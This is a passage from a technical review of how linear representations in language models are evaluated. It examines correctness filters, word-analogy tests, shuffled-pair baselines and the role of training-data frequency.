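Here W† is an approximate inverse of W that uses only W's strongest directions. The experiment adds Δs to the hidden state for "Miles Davis", and the edit counts as a success if "guitar" becomes the top prediction.

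Their dataset has 47 relations, and they evaluated each model only on the facts it completed correctly. GPT-J correctly completed 4,652 of 9,696 factual items (48%), 219 of 374 commonsense items, 507 of 806 linguistic items and 96 of 213 items about social bias, such as the gender associated with an occupation. The rate varies a lot between relations: GPT-J named the right continent for about 84% of landmarks but the right mother for only 18% of people. For small relations, the counts overstate how many items the filter removed. GPT-J was right about 16 of 24 capitals, but the other eight countries apparently served as examples in the prompt, so it got every remaining capital right.

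The filter also lets through some facts that the model may not know. Hernandez and colleagues checked only the first token of each answer, and many university names begin with "University". With GPT-J's tokenizer, the 69 universities in the dataset have only 37 different first tokens, and the 962 mothers have 380. The researchers acknowledge that shared first tokens can inflate the scores.

Even so, unlike a filter that sorts texts by "king" and "queen", this one leaves the hypothesis plenty of room to fail, and it does fail for several relations. Among the facts that passed, faithfulness ranged from 98% for the comparative forms of adjectives to 6% for the chief executives of companies. GPT-J had named all of those chief executives correctly, but the linear map almost never reproduced its answers. A correct answer shows that the information reached the output, but not that a linear map can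 approximate how it got there.

The causality scores are higher, averaging 81%, and across relations they correlate strongly with faithfulness (0.84). Another kind of selection strengthens this correlation, because the researchers chose the layer and the rank of the approximate inverse for each relation to maximize causality. When they chose both to maximize faithfulness instead, the correlation fell to 0.74.

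A faithful map may also be less specific to its relation than its name suggests. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* applies each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation and concludes that the maps extract broad properties that recur across relations. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, found something similar with a more targeted test. They split the map for a country's capital into a constant part and a part that depends on the country, then replaced the second part with its counterpart from the map for a country's largest city. The hybrid map still gave the correct answer for 12 of 22 capitals, as many as the original map.

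### Do wrong answers spoil the map?

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) tested part of the filter in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*. According to the paper, Hernandez and colleagues kept only correct answers because they assumed that a linear map exists only once the model has learned the relation. Merullo and colleagues wanted to compare a model at different stages of training using the same eight examples, but early versions of a model get many of those examples wrong. So they fitted maps for OLMo-7B, an open model with public training data, on sets of examples where the model's answers were all correct, half correct or all incorrect. Average faithfulness and causality were about the same in all three cases.

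If a model completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Sydney", the wrong answer still comes from the computation that the map is meant to approximate. The Jacobian at "Australia" describes how the output would change if the subject changed, and it can be useful even when the output is false.

But the check covers only the eight examples used to fit each map. It does not compare scores on test facts the model gets right with scores on those it gets wrong, where a filter would affect the reported result most directly. Merullo and colleagues also had to leave out relations for which OLMo-7B gave too few wrong answers. Those are the relations it answers most accurately, so the comparison provides little evidence about the cases where one would expect the cleanest linear structure.

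Their other results show that accuracy can be well above or well below linearity. OLMo-7B names a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, but causality for that relation is only 44%. For the relation between a food and its country of origin, causality was 65% at one point in training, when accuracy was only 42%. Such gaps mostly close by the end of training.

### Which way does the filter push the score?

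Faithfulness compares the map with the model, not with the true answer, so it is also defined for the facts that Hernandez and colleagues removed. Rohweder and colleagues later measured it without a correctness filter in a different model, OLMo-3-7B. The table shows some of the relations that both studies include.

| Relation | Hernandez and colleagues: GPT-J, correct answers only | Rohweder and colleagues: OLMo-3-7B, all answers |
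|---|---|---|
| Country's largest city | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Country's capital | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Person's university | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Country's currency | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| Landmark's country | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Company's headquarters | 0.21 | 0.54 |
| Person's father | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Company's chief executive | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Average of all 28 shared relations | 0.52 | 0.66 |

The scores are higher on average without the filter. This doesn't show that filtering lowers them, because the models differ, and because Rohweder and colleagues chose the layer and β separately for each relation, using the same subjects on which they then measured faithfulness. But high scores evidently don't require a correctness filter, and the highest- and lowest-scoring relations are much the same with or without one.

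Keeping only these contexts could plausibly raise or lower a linear map's average score. A model is more likely to be right about famous subjects, and linear maps seem to work better for them. Rohweder and colleagues assembled 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city and for which OLMo-3-7B gets both cities right. The map gave the correct capital for seven of the nine countries from the original dataset, but for only five of the other 13, which are rarer in text. It gave Paris for Ivory Coast and Morocco. If fame matters this much even among facts the model gets right, a filter that favours famous subjects should raise the average score.

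On the other hand, a model that hasn't learned an answer often gives a stock one. A linear map can easily reproduce stock answers, because its constant b can supply the same answer for every subject. Merullo and colleagues prefer causality to faithfulness for this reason. Rohweder and colleagues found that OLMo-3-7B answers "University" for 54 of 91 people when asked where they studied. For two relations about years in presidents' lives, faithfulness was at first a perfect 1.000, because the model and the map both produced the blank space before the number. After the researchers fixed the prompt, the scores were 0.74 and 0.79. Removing wrong answers would remove some of these trivial matches and lower average faithfulness.

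There is little evidence on how strong the upward push might be. Rohweder and colleagues built a readout of what a model is likely to output about a subject after a neutral phrase such as "is known for", and checked how highly it ranked the model's answer to a specific question. Across relations, this measure predicted faithfulness well (correlation 0.74). Within a relation, its correlation with how highly the linear map ranked the same answer was much weaker (median 0.24). A correctness filter chooses between facts in the same relation, so the weaker figure is the relevant one. But it may be too low because the dataset contains ambiguous names. For an actor named Thommessen, the readout's top token points to a law firm of that name.

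The cleanest test would use one model and one set of maps and report faithfulness separately for the facts the model gets right and the facts it gets wrong. Hernandez and colleagues could have run this test with the more than 5,000 facts they removed. Sakata and colleagues compared a looser and a tighter filter, but their comparison can't replace this test because both of their sets contained only correct answers.

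### What the filters are for

Most positions in a web page do not come before a verb. Where Gemma is about to output a comma, the concept probability is only a ratio of two tiny numbers, so the evaluation needs a rule for selecting contexts where the concept is relevant. The claim can include that rule, and "contexts in which the model is about to output a verb" is a good evaluation distribution.

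This argument supports filtering on relevance, but the 0.7 rule also filters on confidence. A rule that filters only on relevance could require B + T to be at least 0.7 without requiring the top tokens to come from one group. It would remove the commas and keep "Every summer they", where "go" and "went" are nearly tied. Researchers could then see whether the concept probability rises smoothly along the proposed direction or the pattern holds only at the extremes.

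The case for filtering is stronger for facts. If GPT-J never learned who runs a company, no hidden state contains the name, so a map's failure to find it is not evidence about whether knowledge is linear. Hernandez and colleagues could reasonably reply to a critic that they were studying only how models retrieve facts they have learned.

But a wrong output does not always mean the model lacks the knowledge, as their own experiments show. They took facts that GPT-J gets right and wrote prompts to make it get them wrong, for instance by stating twice that the capital of England is Oslo before asking for the capital. Over 11,891 such prompts, the correct answer was GPT-J's top prediction only 2% of the time. When they applied the relation's linear map to the hidden state at the last mention of the subject, the correct answer came first 54% of the time. When the prompts instead told the model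 to repeat the false statement exactly, the figures were 3% and 63%. A filter that required the correct output in the tested context would have discarded nearly all of these cases.

The experiment works because it uses one prompt to establish which facts the model can recall and another to test the representation. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* does the same when it trains probes on dishonest answers. It keeps only questions that the model answered correctly when first asked, then takes the activations from a later, dishonest response. In both designs the filter still favours facts that the model recalls reliably, but the output in the tested context is no longer used as the label, so the probe or map can be right even when the output is wrong.

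## What do word pairs prove when they come from a curated list or another language model?

Word pairs avoid the problem of the prediction filter, because an unembedding vector is a fixed part of the model and no context has to produce the expected word. But someone still has to decide that "king" belongs with "queen" and "bus" with "seats", and which other pairs to put beside them. If the differences point in a similar direction, there may be a real regularity in how the model gets from one word to its partner, or the left-hand words may just be a different kind of word from the right-hand ones. Researchers first found this ambiguity in word vectors that predate today's language models.

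### The trouble with analogy tests

The king-and-queen result of Mikolov and colleagues became a standard test. Researchers take three words a, a* and b, such as "man", "woman" and "king", compute b + a* − a, and find the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the result. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The answer is correct if that word is b*, here "queen". Most researchers also exclude a, a* and b from the possible answers, a rule that is easy to overlook.

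Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, tested the effect of removing that rule. He used vectors from word2vec, a popular method for learning them from text, and the 14 relations in the Google test set. Without the rule, the nearest word was nearly always one of the words in the question, with b nearest in 93% of cases and a* in another 5%.

With the rule in place, Linzen left out the offset a* − a and returned the nearest neighbour of b. For plurals, this was right 70% of the time. Moving in the opposite direction from the offset still got 45%, because "bananas" is so close to "banana" that almost any method finds it. The full method always beat these baselines, but by margins that varied widely between relations. Of the three sets of vectors he compared, the one with the lowest accuracy (53%) had the largest lead over the nearest-neighbour baseline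 (42 points), and so gave the best evidence of consistent offsets.

He also reversed the questions. If "code" is to "coding" as "scream" is to "screaming", then "coding" is to "code" as "screaming" is to "scream". Reversing the question only flips the sign of the offset, so a pure test of offsets should give the same score both ways. Accuracy fell by 11 percentage points on average, and from 69% to 17% for American cities and their states, where many cities share one state.

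A little geometry explains why b keeps winning. Write o_a = a* − a and o_b = b* − b for the two offsets, and let all the word vectors have length 1. Then b* beats b only if

o_a · o_b > ½ |o_b|²

When the offsets are equally long, this means the angle between them must be less than 60°, or their cosine more than 0.5. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, derived a version of this condition and measured how far real offsets are from meeting it. In word2vec, the average cosine between two offsets of the same relation was about 0.3 for grammatical endings and lower for other relations. Accuracy on the endings was 69% with the rule and 10% without it. They also split the test's score into parts and found that the similarity between b and b* contributes more than the similarity between the offsets. Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (too Many) Problems of Analogical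 Reasoning with Word Vectors*, had already objected to this dependence on similarity and rejected the analogy test as a benchmark.

The vectors may still have regular directions, because an average cosine of 0.3 is far above chance in a space with hundreds of dimensions. But the analogy test is a poor way to find out what that cosine means.

### Which relations make the list

The score also depends on which relations the test includes. In the Google test set, 57% of the questions about meaning concern capitals and countries. *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings* (Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka, 2016) introduced BATS, a test set built to be more balanced, with 50 word pairs for each of 40 relations. There are ten relations each for inflection ("follow", "follows"), derivation ("create", "recreate"), encyclopedic knowledge ("dog", "bark") and lexicographic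 relations such as synonyms, opposites and parts of things.

The drop in GloVe's score between the two tests, which Lee and colleagues mention, also appears when both tests use the same vectors. Gladkova and colleagues tested one set of GloVe vectors, which scored 80.4% on the Google set and 28.5% on BATS. A second model, built from co-occurrence counts, scored 77% on capitals and 71% on regular plurals, but 25% on male and female nouns, the textbook example, and 0% on animals and their shelters.

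BATS is the harder test, but it also has selection effects and tests common words. For the inflections and derivations, Gladkova and colleagues removed words that WordNet lists under more than one part of speech, then took the 50 most frequent pairs in their corpus. For the other relations, they kept ambiguous words. They explain that excluding these would have left mostly rare words, which lower accuracy by themselves.

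The 2023 study by Park and colleagues takes 18 concepts from BATS, mostly grammatical ones. Nine are inflections, covering every kind in BATS, and six are derivations. Only two are encyclopedic (things and their colours, males and females). Only one of the ten lexicographic relations appears, thing and part, and it is the only concept that failed the study's test. The single-token rule probably explains some of the gaps, since a word like "lifeless" or "overused" is unlikely to have its own token. The success rate of 26 out of 27 still applies only to this mixture of relations, and a sample spread evenly over BATS might well have produced more failures.

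Two of the concepts that ChatGPT-4 supplied, small to big ("brief", "long") and frequent to infrequent synonym ("bad", "terrible"), do resemble lexicographic relations, and both passed. But their pairs have a fixed order, which a relation needs if it is to have a fixed direction. The small word always comes first, for example, whereas BATS's opposites, such as "clean" and "dirty" or "up" and "down", have no common order.

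### What 100,000 random pairs rule out

Park and colleagues don't use the analogy test, so the objections to its exclusion rule don't apply to their work. Their leave-one-out test takes the difference between the two vectors in each pair and projects it onto the concept direction by computing its inner product with a unit vector in that direction. It then compares the projections of counterfactual pairs with those of random pairs.

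A cosine is the projection divided by the length of the difference, so a pair can have a large projection and still a small cosine. The paper's inner product rescales the space so that the words of the vocabulary have a variance of 1 along every direction. For two words drawn independently from the whole vocabulary, the difference has an average projection of 0 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4, whatever the concept. Over all 4,096 dimensions, the typical length of such a difference is √(2 × 4,096), or about 91. If a counterfactual pair had a difference of this length and a projection of 10, it would be about seven standard deviations from the average random pair in a histogram. Its cosine with the concept direction would be only 0.11, an angle of 84°. Real counterfactual pairs may have shorter differences, which would make the cosine larger, but the histogram alone doesn't show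 whether they do.

There is a more basic limit. Pairing "king" with "aunt" would leave the concept direction unchanged, and it would leave the average projection unchanged too. Let a₁, …, aₙ be the vectors of the male words and b₁, …, bₙ those of the female words, and re-match them in any way at all, so that male word i now goes with female word π(i). The mean difference is

(1/n) Σ [b_π(i) − a_i] = (1/n) Σ b_i − (1/n) Σ a_i = b̄ − ā

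because re-matching only changes the order in which we add up the female words. Let u be the unit vector along b̄ − ā. The average projection onto it is

(1/n) Σ u · [b_π(i) − a_i] = u · (b̄ − ā) = |b̄ − ā|

and this doesn't depend on π either. A high average therefore shows that the two groups of words have different means. It doesn't show that the differences are parallel.

Leaving one pair out breaks the exact equality, but only slightly. Write m for b̄ − ā and L for the average squared length of the differences. The average inner product between a pair's difference and the mean of all the other differences is

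|m|² − (L − |m|²)/(n − 1)

Only L depends on the matching, and with 50 pairs it has a weight of 1/49.

Suppose we have 50 pairs, and each pair's difference vector is the sum of a shared part of length 1 and a private part of length 3. All these parts are at right angles to one another. The inner product of any two differences is then 1, and each has a squared length of 1 + 9 = 10, so the cosine between them is 0.1. The angle between them is about 84°, which is far from parallel.

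If we average 49 of the pairs and leave one out, the shared part is unchanged, while the private parts mostly cancel, leaving a remainder of length 3/√49 = 0.43. The mean has length √(1 + 9/49) = 1.09, so whichever pair is left out, its difference has a projection of 1/1.09 = 0.92 onto the mean's direction, or 92% of the shared part. Projections of random pairs would centre on zero. The left-out pair's private part is three times as long as its shared part but adds nothing to the projection, because it lies at right angles to the mean. With 11 pairs, the number available for gender, the projection would be 0.73.

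The effect of re-matching depends on where the private parts come from. If they belong to the individual words, and "king" shares nothing with "queen" that it doesn't also share with "aunt", re-matching changes nothing. But suppose both words of a pair contain a topic, such as royalty, as a vector of length 2. In the correct pairs the topic cancels, leaving, say, a private part of length 1. Re-matching leaves two different topics in the difference.

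| Invented set of 50 pairs | Average cosine between differences | Leave-one-out projection |
|---|---|---|
| Partners have nothing special in common, correct pairs | 0.10 | 0.92 |
| Same words, re-matched | 0.10 | 0.92 |
| Partners share a topic, correct pairs | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Same words, re-matched | 0.08 | 0.83 |

When we scramble the pairs in the set with topics, the cosine falls to a sixth of its value, but the projection falls by only 16%. All four rows look impressive if we consider only the projections.

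The random-pair test still shows which way steering pushes each pair, which is useful. Because of how Park and colleagues construct their steering vector, the projection of a pair's difference is exactly the rate at which steering changes the log-odds of that pair's second word over its first, so a positive projection means that steering favors the second word. A direction that separates two classes of words may be most of what a user wants for gender or tense, but it isn't for countries and capitals, since a direction that leads from country names to city names contains nothing that links France to Paris in particular. Separating the classes is also not enough to meet Park and colleagues' own definition, which requires parallel differences.

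### Shuffling the pairs

The obvious remedy is a shuffled-pair baseline, which compares the real pairs with scrambled ones made from the same words. Fournier and colleagues built their measure, the pairing consistency score, around this baseline. For each BATS relation, they keep the first words in place and permute the second words, avoiding any true pair. They compute the cosine between every two difference vectors, for the true pairs and for 50 scrambled versions. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen cosine from the true pairs is higher than one from the scrambled pairs, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

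The table gives their averages for word2vec. In the third row, the first words come from one relation and the second words from another relation of the same type, paired at random. For inflectional relations, this could mean pairing singular nouns with past-tense verbs.

| | Inflection | Derivation | Encyclopedic | Lexicographic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cosine, true pairs | 0.295 | 0.156 | 0.198 | 0.031 |
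| Average cosine, scrambled pairs | 0.111 | 0.088 | 0.170 | 0.015 |
| Average cosine, mismatched relations | 0.147 | 0.120 | 0.260 | 0.093 |
| Pairing consistency (chance = 0.5) | 0.851 | 0.679 | 0.559 | 0.539 |

When both words of every pair were random, the average cosine was 0.000. Park and colleagues also use random pairs of this kind as their baseline, but every other set that Fournier and colleagues tried scored higher, including the nonsense relations. For encyclopedic and lexicographic relations, the differences were more parallel in the nonsense sets than in the real ones. A coherent class on one side of the list is enough to raise the average. With random first words and the real second words, the encyclopedic average was still 0.204.

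Scrambling the pairs leaves 86% of the average cosine for encyclopedic relations, so nearly all of the alignment between "France to Paris" and "China to Beijing" could come from the gap between countries and cities. For inflections it leaves only 38%, and the consistency score is far above chance. Since re-matching hardly changes the average inner product between differences, the correct pairs must have higher cosines mainly because their differences are shorter. "Follow" and "follows" share nearly everything except the ending, so little remains after subtraction. This is a substantial regularity, because one common shift takes most words close to their own partners, but it isn't parallelism in the strict sense, since a cosine of 0.295 is an angle of 73°.

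So the critics were right to fault the analogy test, but word vectors do encode regularities as directions, over and above similarity, at least for grammar. *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies* (2021) reaches the same conclusion and leaves open how the vectors come to encode them.

Fournier and colleagues also scored the token vectors of two early language models. BERT scored 0.82 for inflection and 0.63 for derivation, and GPT-2 scored 0.65 and 0.73. GPT-2's scores for encyclopedic and lexicographic relations were 0.513 and 0.508, barely distinguishable from chance. GPT-2 uses the same vectors for input and output, so its token vectors are unembedding vectors like the ones in the 2023 study. Its scores can't replace a shuffled-pair test on LLaMA-2, because LLaMA-2 is much larger and Park and colleagues use a different inner product, which changes every angle. But the scores make it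 risky to assume that all 26 concepts would pass such a test. I expect the verb forms and plurals would do best.

The baseline also needs enough pairs. The four pronoun pairs in the 2023 study give only six cosines and can be scrambled in only nine ways without recreating a true pair.

The best defence of the random-pair test is that a concept can fail it. The list of things and their parts did, so success isn't automatic. But that failure is also what one would expect if the test mostly detects different classes of words. A seat is a thing too, so the two sides of that list have little reason to differ on average. Colour words are a class of their own, and the list of things and their colours passed, although the relation between "ant" and "black" hardly looks more systematic than the one between "bus" and "seats". English also has few common colour words, so several of the 21 colour pairs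 probably end in the same one. Leaving out the pair "ant" and "black" doesn't remove "black" from the direction if another black thing is on the list.

### Common words and accidental differences

The single-token rule adds to BATS's existing bias toward common words, because tokenizers generally give single tokens to frequent strings. Word frequency can distort a concept direction when the second word of most pairs is rarer than the first, as is probably true of "begin" and "beginner" or "agree" and "agreement". Whether models also represent common words more linearly because those words appear more often in the training data is a separate, more complicated question.

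When Park and colleagues measured overlap in LLaMA-2 with the ordinary inner product, their frequent-to-infrequent direction overlapped with the directions of many concepts that should be unrelated to word frequency. The overlaps were much smaller when they used their own inner product. A study that computes plain cosines between concept directions could therefore mistake a shared difference in word frequency for a relation between the concepts.

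Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, raise the related problem that a word pair can illustrate several concepts at once. "King" and "queen" are an example of male and female, but also of words starting with "k" and "q", and of neighbouring cards in a deck. A longer list helps with these coincidences because other pairs, such as "uncle" and "aunt", don't share them. It doesn't help with a difference that nearly all the pairs share, such as one word being rarer or capitalized.

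Their other objection is that many concepts have no word pairs. For example, no single token makes "The earth is flat" untrue. They use contrasting prompts instead, and divide each difference by its length before adding them up. The re-matching proof then no longer holds, because short differences count for more and correct pairs tend to have shorter differences than scrambled ones.

### Examples that come readily to mind

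A list can favour typical words even after controlling for word frequency. *Consistency Without Alignment* (Huynh, 2026) measured this in a list made by people. The paper tests language models on a word game, using only concepts that also appear as cue words in a large collection of human word associations. This requirement kept 87.1% of natural kinds, such as animals and plants, but only 62.1% of artifacts.

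Huynh traces the gap to how the compilers built the collection. They began with words from earlier studies and added words that participants often gave as responses, so a word's inclusion depended largely on how readily people think of it. Rarity in text doesn't explain the gap, which was just as large among the rarest quarter of the words (26.4 points, against 25.0 overall). In a statistical model of which words made the list, corpus frequency was a strong predictor, but its coefficient fell from 2.95 to 0.47 when Huynh added how often people produce each word. Matching the words on corpus frequency would therefore not have removed the bias.

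A language model asked for examples of male and female nouns will probably list "king" and "queen" or "actor" and "actress" well before "fox" and "vixen", and typical pairs will probably align better than unusual ones. But Huynh's figures concern a human list and don't measure alignment, so we can't use them to estimate how large this effect is for pairs that a language model wrote.

How freely the writer can choose words also depends on the concept. Of the pairs that ChatGPT-4 wrote for the 2023 study, 34 match a word with its capitalized form and four match a pronoun with its possessive, which left almost nothing to choose. Another 138 are translations. ChatGPT-4 could choose which words to translate, and the examples that Park and colleagues print ("April", "année", "Arbeit") are very common, but the translation of each word is mostly fixed. ChatGPT-4 could choose both words only in the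 52 pairs for size and for infrequent synonyms, which make up 8% of all the pairs in the study. Even a strong preference for typical examples in those pairs would affect only two of the 27 concepts.

Writing sentences leaves much more room for choice than picking word pairs. Four of the 15 contexts that ChatGPT-4 wrote for "king" are nearly the same definition: "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", "A sovereign ruler in a monarchy is often a", "A male sovereign who reigns over a kingdom is a" and "Every kingdom has its ruler, typically a". Two more are about lions. The sample is small and even less varied than its size suggests. ChatGPT-4 may not be the only cause, since a near-definition is more likely than an ordinary sentence from a novel to pass the filter on LLaMA-2's top prediction.

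The verb dictionary in the 2026 study by Park and colleagues is at the other extreme, because Claude only sorted and completed the forms of verbs that Gemma produced. English grammar determines the correct forms, and anyone can check them in a dictionary, so Claude's choices are unlikely to explain the results. The prompts that produced the verbs are a likelier source of bias. For example, "I don't want to" favors verbs for things people do, such as "go" or "talk", over verbs such as "rain" or "consist". The study's English-to-French pairs depend a little more on Claude's judgement, because "know" can be translated as "savoir" or "connaître", and the choice determines which French vector is used in the comparison.

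## Does linear structure reflect what the model saw often or memorized?

The single-token rule and the correctness filter both tend to keep material that appears often in the training data. If models also represent frequent material more linearly, then frequent stimuli are more likely both to be kept and to score high, so the average over the kept stimuli is too high.

Frequency, memorization and contamination are different things. Frequency is how often something appears in the training data, where "Paris" appears far more often than "Yamoussoukro". A memorized fact is one the model can recall in many wordings, such as that Paris is the capital of France. Studies of factual knowledge are meant to measure this recall, so it isn't a flaw in them. A memorized passage is a string the model can continue word for word. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) uses a strict version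 of this definition, in which the model receives 32 tokens from its training data and must produce the next 32 exactly. Contamination means that the test stimuli, or the list they came from, are in the training data, whether or not the model can recite them.

### Counting facts in two trillion tokens

Merullo and colleagues have the most detailed evidence on frequency. They tested whether linear relational embeddings work better for relations whose subjects and objects appear together more often. They started with the 25 factual relations in Hernandez and colleagues' dataset and dropped the one linking landmarks to continents, because 74% of its answers are Antarctica. They fitted embeddings for each of the other 24 relations in OLMo-7B, OLMo-1B and GPT-J.

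OLMo's developers published its training data in a form that lets researchers reconstruct every batch in order. Merullo and colleagues searched about 2 trillion tokens of this data for 10,488 subjects and objects. They counted a co-occurrence whenever both terms appeared in the same training sequence, so a sentence about a flight from Paris to the south of France counts toward the capital relation even though it doesn't state that Paris is the capital. They couldn't reconstruct GPT-J's batches, so they counted co-occurrences within whole documents, which gives slightly higher numbers.

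Each map's causality score is the share of edits through the map that change the model's answer as intended. A relation's average subject-object co-occurrence count correlated with causality at 0.82, compared with 0.66 for counts of the subjects alone and 0.59 for counts of the objects alone. Average causality exceeded 0.9 once this co-occurrence count passed about 1,000 in OLMo-7B, 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in OLMo-1B. A count of 1,000 is small for a corpus of this size, at one co-occurrence per 2 billion tokens.

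The researchers repeated the measurement at eight points in OLMo's training, from 41 billion tokens to 2 trillion. Relations that had passed the threshold early in training very likely had good maps by then. This rules out one explanation, that counts and causality rise together only because everything improves during training.

For the relation between stars and their constellations, OLMo-7B's accuracy is 84% but causality is only 44%. This relation is rare, and the two names co-occur only about 21 times on average. The relation between products and the companies that make them is also rare and has a similar gap between accuracy and causality. So a model can answer questions about rare pairs without a good linear map from one name to the other.

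Passing the threshold seems to be enough for a good linear map, at least for these relations, but some relations have good maps without passing it. Merullo and colleagues write in their abstract that linear representations form "consistently (but not exclusively)" above the threshold. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), which studies how token frequency affects the parts of a model that researchers identify as responsible for a task, overstates the finding by saying that linear representations form only above the threshold. Merullo and colleagues come close to saying this in their own conclusion.

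### What the correlation leaves open

Twenty-four relations is a small sample. If they were independent observations, a correlation of 0.82 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.62 to 0.92. Measuring the same relations at eight points in training doesn't add relations to the sample.

The relations differ in more than frequency. Countries and their largest cities co-occur much more often than companies and their chief executives. But a country's largest city also rarely changes, while a company replaces its chief executive every few years, and people's names often take several tokens. Any of these differences could affect how well a linear map works. Merullo and colleagues say they can't draw causal conclusions, because that would require retraining models on altered data.

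Another limit is that the counts are averages. If one pair in a relation of 100 co-occurs 100,000 times and the rest never do, the average is 1,000. We therefore can't tell from the threshold whether a particular fact with 1,000 co-occurrences will fit the map, or whether a rare fact can fit because the other facts in its relation are common.

Merullo and colleagues have some evidence about single facts. They trained a random forest, which averages the guesses of many decision trees, to estimate how often a term appears in the training data from how well the linear map works for it. On relations left out of its training, the forest estimated the object's count to within a factor of ten about 70% of the time, far more often than a version that used only the model's probabilities and accuracy. Co-occurrence counts were harder to estimate. When the forest was trained on GPT-J and tested on OLMo-7B,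 68% of its estimates were within a factor of ten, compared with 67% for always guessing the average. It did better when trained on OLMo-7B and tested on GPT-J, at 76% compared with 57%. The link between co-occurrence and linearity is much clearer for whole relations than for the individual facts within them.

One of their errors shows how much can depend on the choice of stimulus. Prince William and Prince Harry have the same mother, and her name appears 27,094 times in GPT-J's training data. The forest estimated 5,826 appearances from the map's scores for William and 131 from its scores for Harry.

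The correlation is also weaker outside encyclopedic facts, at 0.42 over eight commonsense relations, such as fruits and their outside colours. Merullo and colleagues point out that co-occurrence is a poorer measure here, because a model can learn what a historian does from text that doesn't contain the phrase "researching history". A low correlation could mean that frequency matters less for these relations or that the counts miss most of the relevant text.

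### Why word statistics could produce parallel differences

There is a theoretical reason to expect text statistics to produce linear structure, but it doesn't depend on raw frequency. The usual quantity is pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words appear near each other with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(x, y) = log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

Dividing by p(x) and p(y) corrects for how common each word is. Two rare words that nearly always appear together have a high PMI, while "the" and "of" have a low PMI even though they appear together very often.

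*Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2018) works out when word2vec and GloVe vectors form exact analogies, using a shifted version of pointwise mutual information (PMI), csPMI(x, y) = PMI(x, y) + log p(x, y). The paper assumes, among other things, that the vectors reproduce the text statistics without error. Under its assumptions, the vectors for the analogy "king" is to "queen" as "man" is to "woman" form a perfect parallelogram if and only if "king" and "queen" have the same csPMI as "man" and "woman", "king" and "man" have the same csPMI as "queen" and "woman", and the statistics of the four words lie in a plane.

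None of these conditions requires the words to be frequent. Frequency matters because real vectors do have errors, and the errors are larger for rare pairs. In vectors trained on Wikipedia, analogies between common countries and their capitals were right 95.4% of the time, and the median pair co-occurred 3,436.5 times. For countries and currencies, the accuracy was 9.2% and the median was 19. The categories between these extremes follow the trend loosely:

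| Category | Median co-occurrences | Analogy accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| City and US state | 4,483 | 74.4% |
| Common country and capital | 3,436.5 | 95.4% |
| Past tense | 444 | 65.1% |
| Comparative adjective | 194.5 | 87.2% |
| Opposite | 49 | 55.4% |
| Adjective and adverb | 46 | 50.0% |
| Country and currency | 19 | 9.2% |

Across all 14 categories, the rank correlation between frequency and accuracy was 0.71. Accuracy was also lower in categories whose pairs varied more in csPMI (correlation −0.70), as the theorem predicts.

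However, these accuracies come from the standard analogy test, and Linzen showed that word pairs can score well on it because their words are close together, even when their offsets are not parallel. Ethayarajh and colleagues' theory implies that words with a higher csPMI are closer together, and their measurements agree (the correlation between squared distance and negative csPMI is 0.50). Pairs that co-occur often could therefore score well because their words are close together, so the table can't show that frequency makes the offsets more parallel.

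*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) explains the parallel differences with a simpler model of language. In this model, each word is a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or feminine, and each attribute multiplies the probability that two words co-occur by its own factor. Taking logarithms turns the product of these factors into a sum. In vectors built from that sum, changing one attribute adds the same vector whatever the other attributes are.

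Korchinski and colleagues' model also predicts that "king" and "queen" can form an analogy with "man" and "woman" even if the two words in each pair never appear together. With eight attributes there are 256 possible words, and the vector for "king" depends on how often it co-occurs with each of them. Deleting its co-occurrences with "queen" changes only one of those 256 numbers. They tested this on Wikipedia statistics for 10,000 words. For each category of analogy, they set the co-occurrences between paired words to zero, and accuracy barely fell.

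This makes the 0.82 harder to interpret. Perhaps subjects and objects that often appear together are just those that many texts discuss, and the linear structure comes mostly from the rest of those texts. But Korchinski and colleagues studied fixed word vectors, and to recall who runs a company, a language model may well need training sentences that name both the company and the person.

### From word vectors to language models

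Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, extend this reasoning to next-word prediction. Take all the contexts that leave the gender of the next word open, and suppose the odds of female over male are the same in every one of them, whether the word is royal or not. Log-odds are inner products with the context embedding, so for all those contexts

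λ(x)·[γ(queen) − γ(king)] = λ(x)·[γ(woman) − γ(man)]

Subtracting one side from the other shows that the gap between the two word differences is at right angles to every such context embedding, so the two differences must be identical within the space those embeddings span.

The condition holds if concepts are statistically independent, but real text violates it. For example, the odds of "queen" over "king" differ between a book about Tudor England and a book about chess. Jiang and colleagues therefore add an argument about training. After "She became the", male nouns are nearly impossible, and after "He became the", female ones are. As gradient descent pushes those probabilities towards zero, it turns the difference between the vectors for "queen" and "king" towards the direction that best separates the two contexts. The same contexts act on "aunt" and "uncle", so the differences for all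 gender pairs converge on one direction. The proof covers only this part of the training problem, not the training of a whole language model.

In simulations with three to seven concepts, the average cosine between differences for the same concept was at least 0.97. But the probabilities used to generate the data were all between 0.3 and 0.7, so even the rarest combination of seven concepts appears, on average, at least once in about 4,600 draws, whereas many English words appear less than once in a million. Linear structure also survived when some combinations were left out of training, but the simulations don't reproduce the long tail of rare words.

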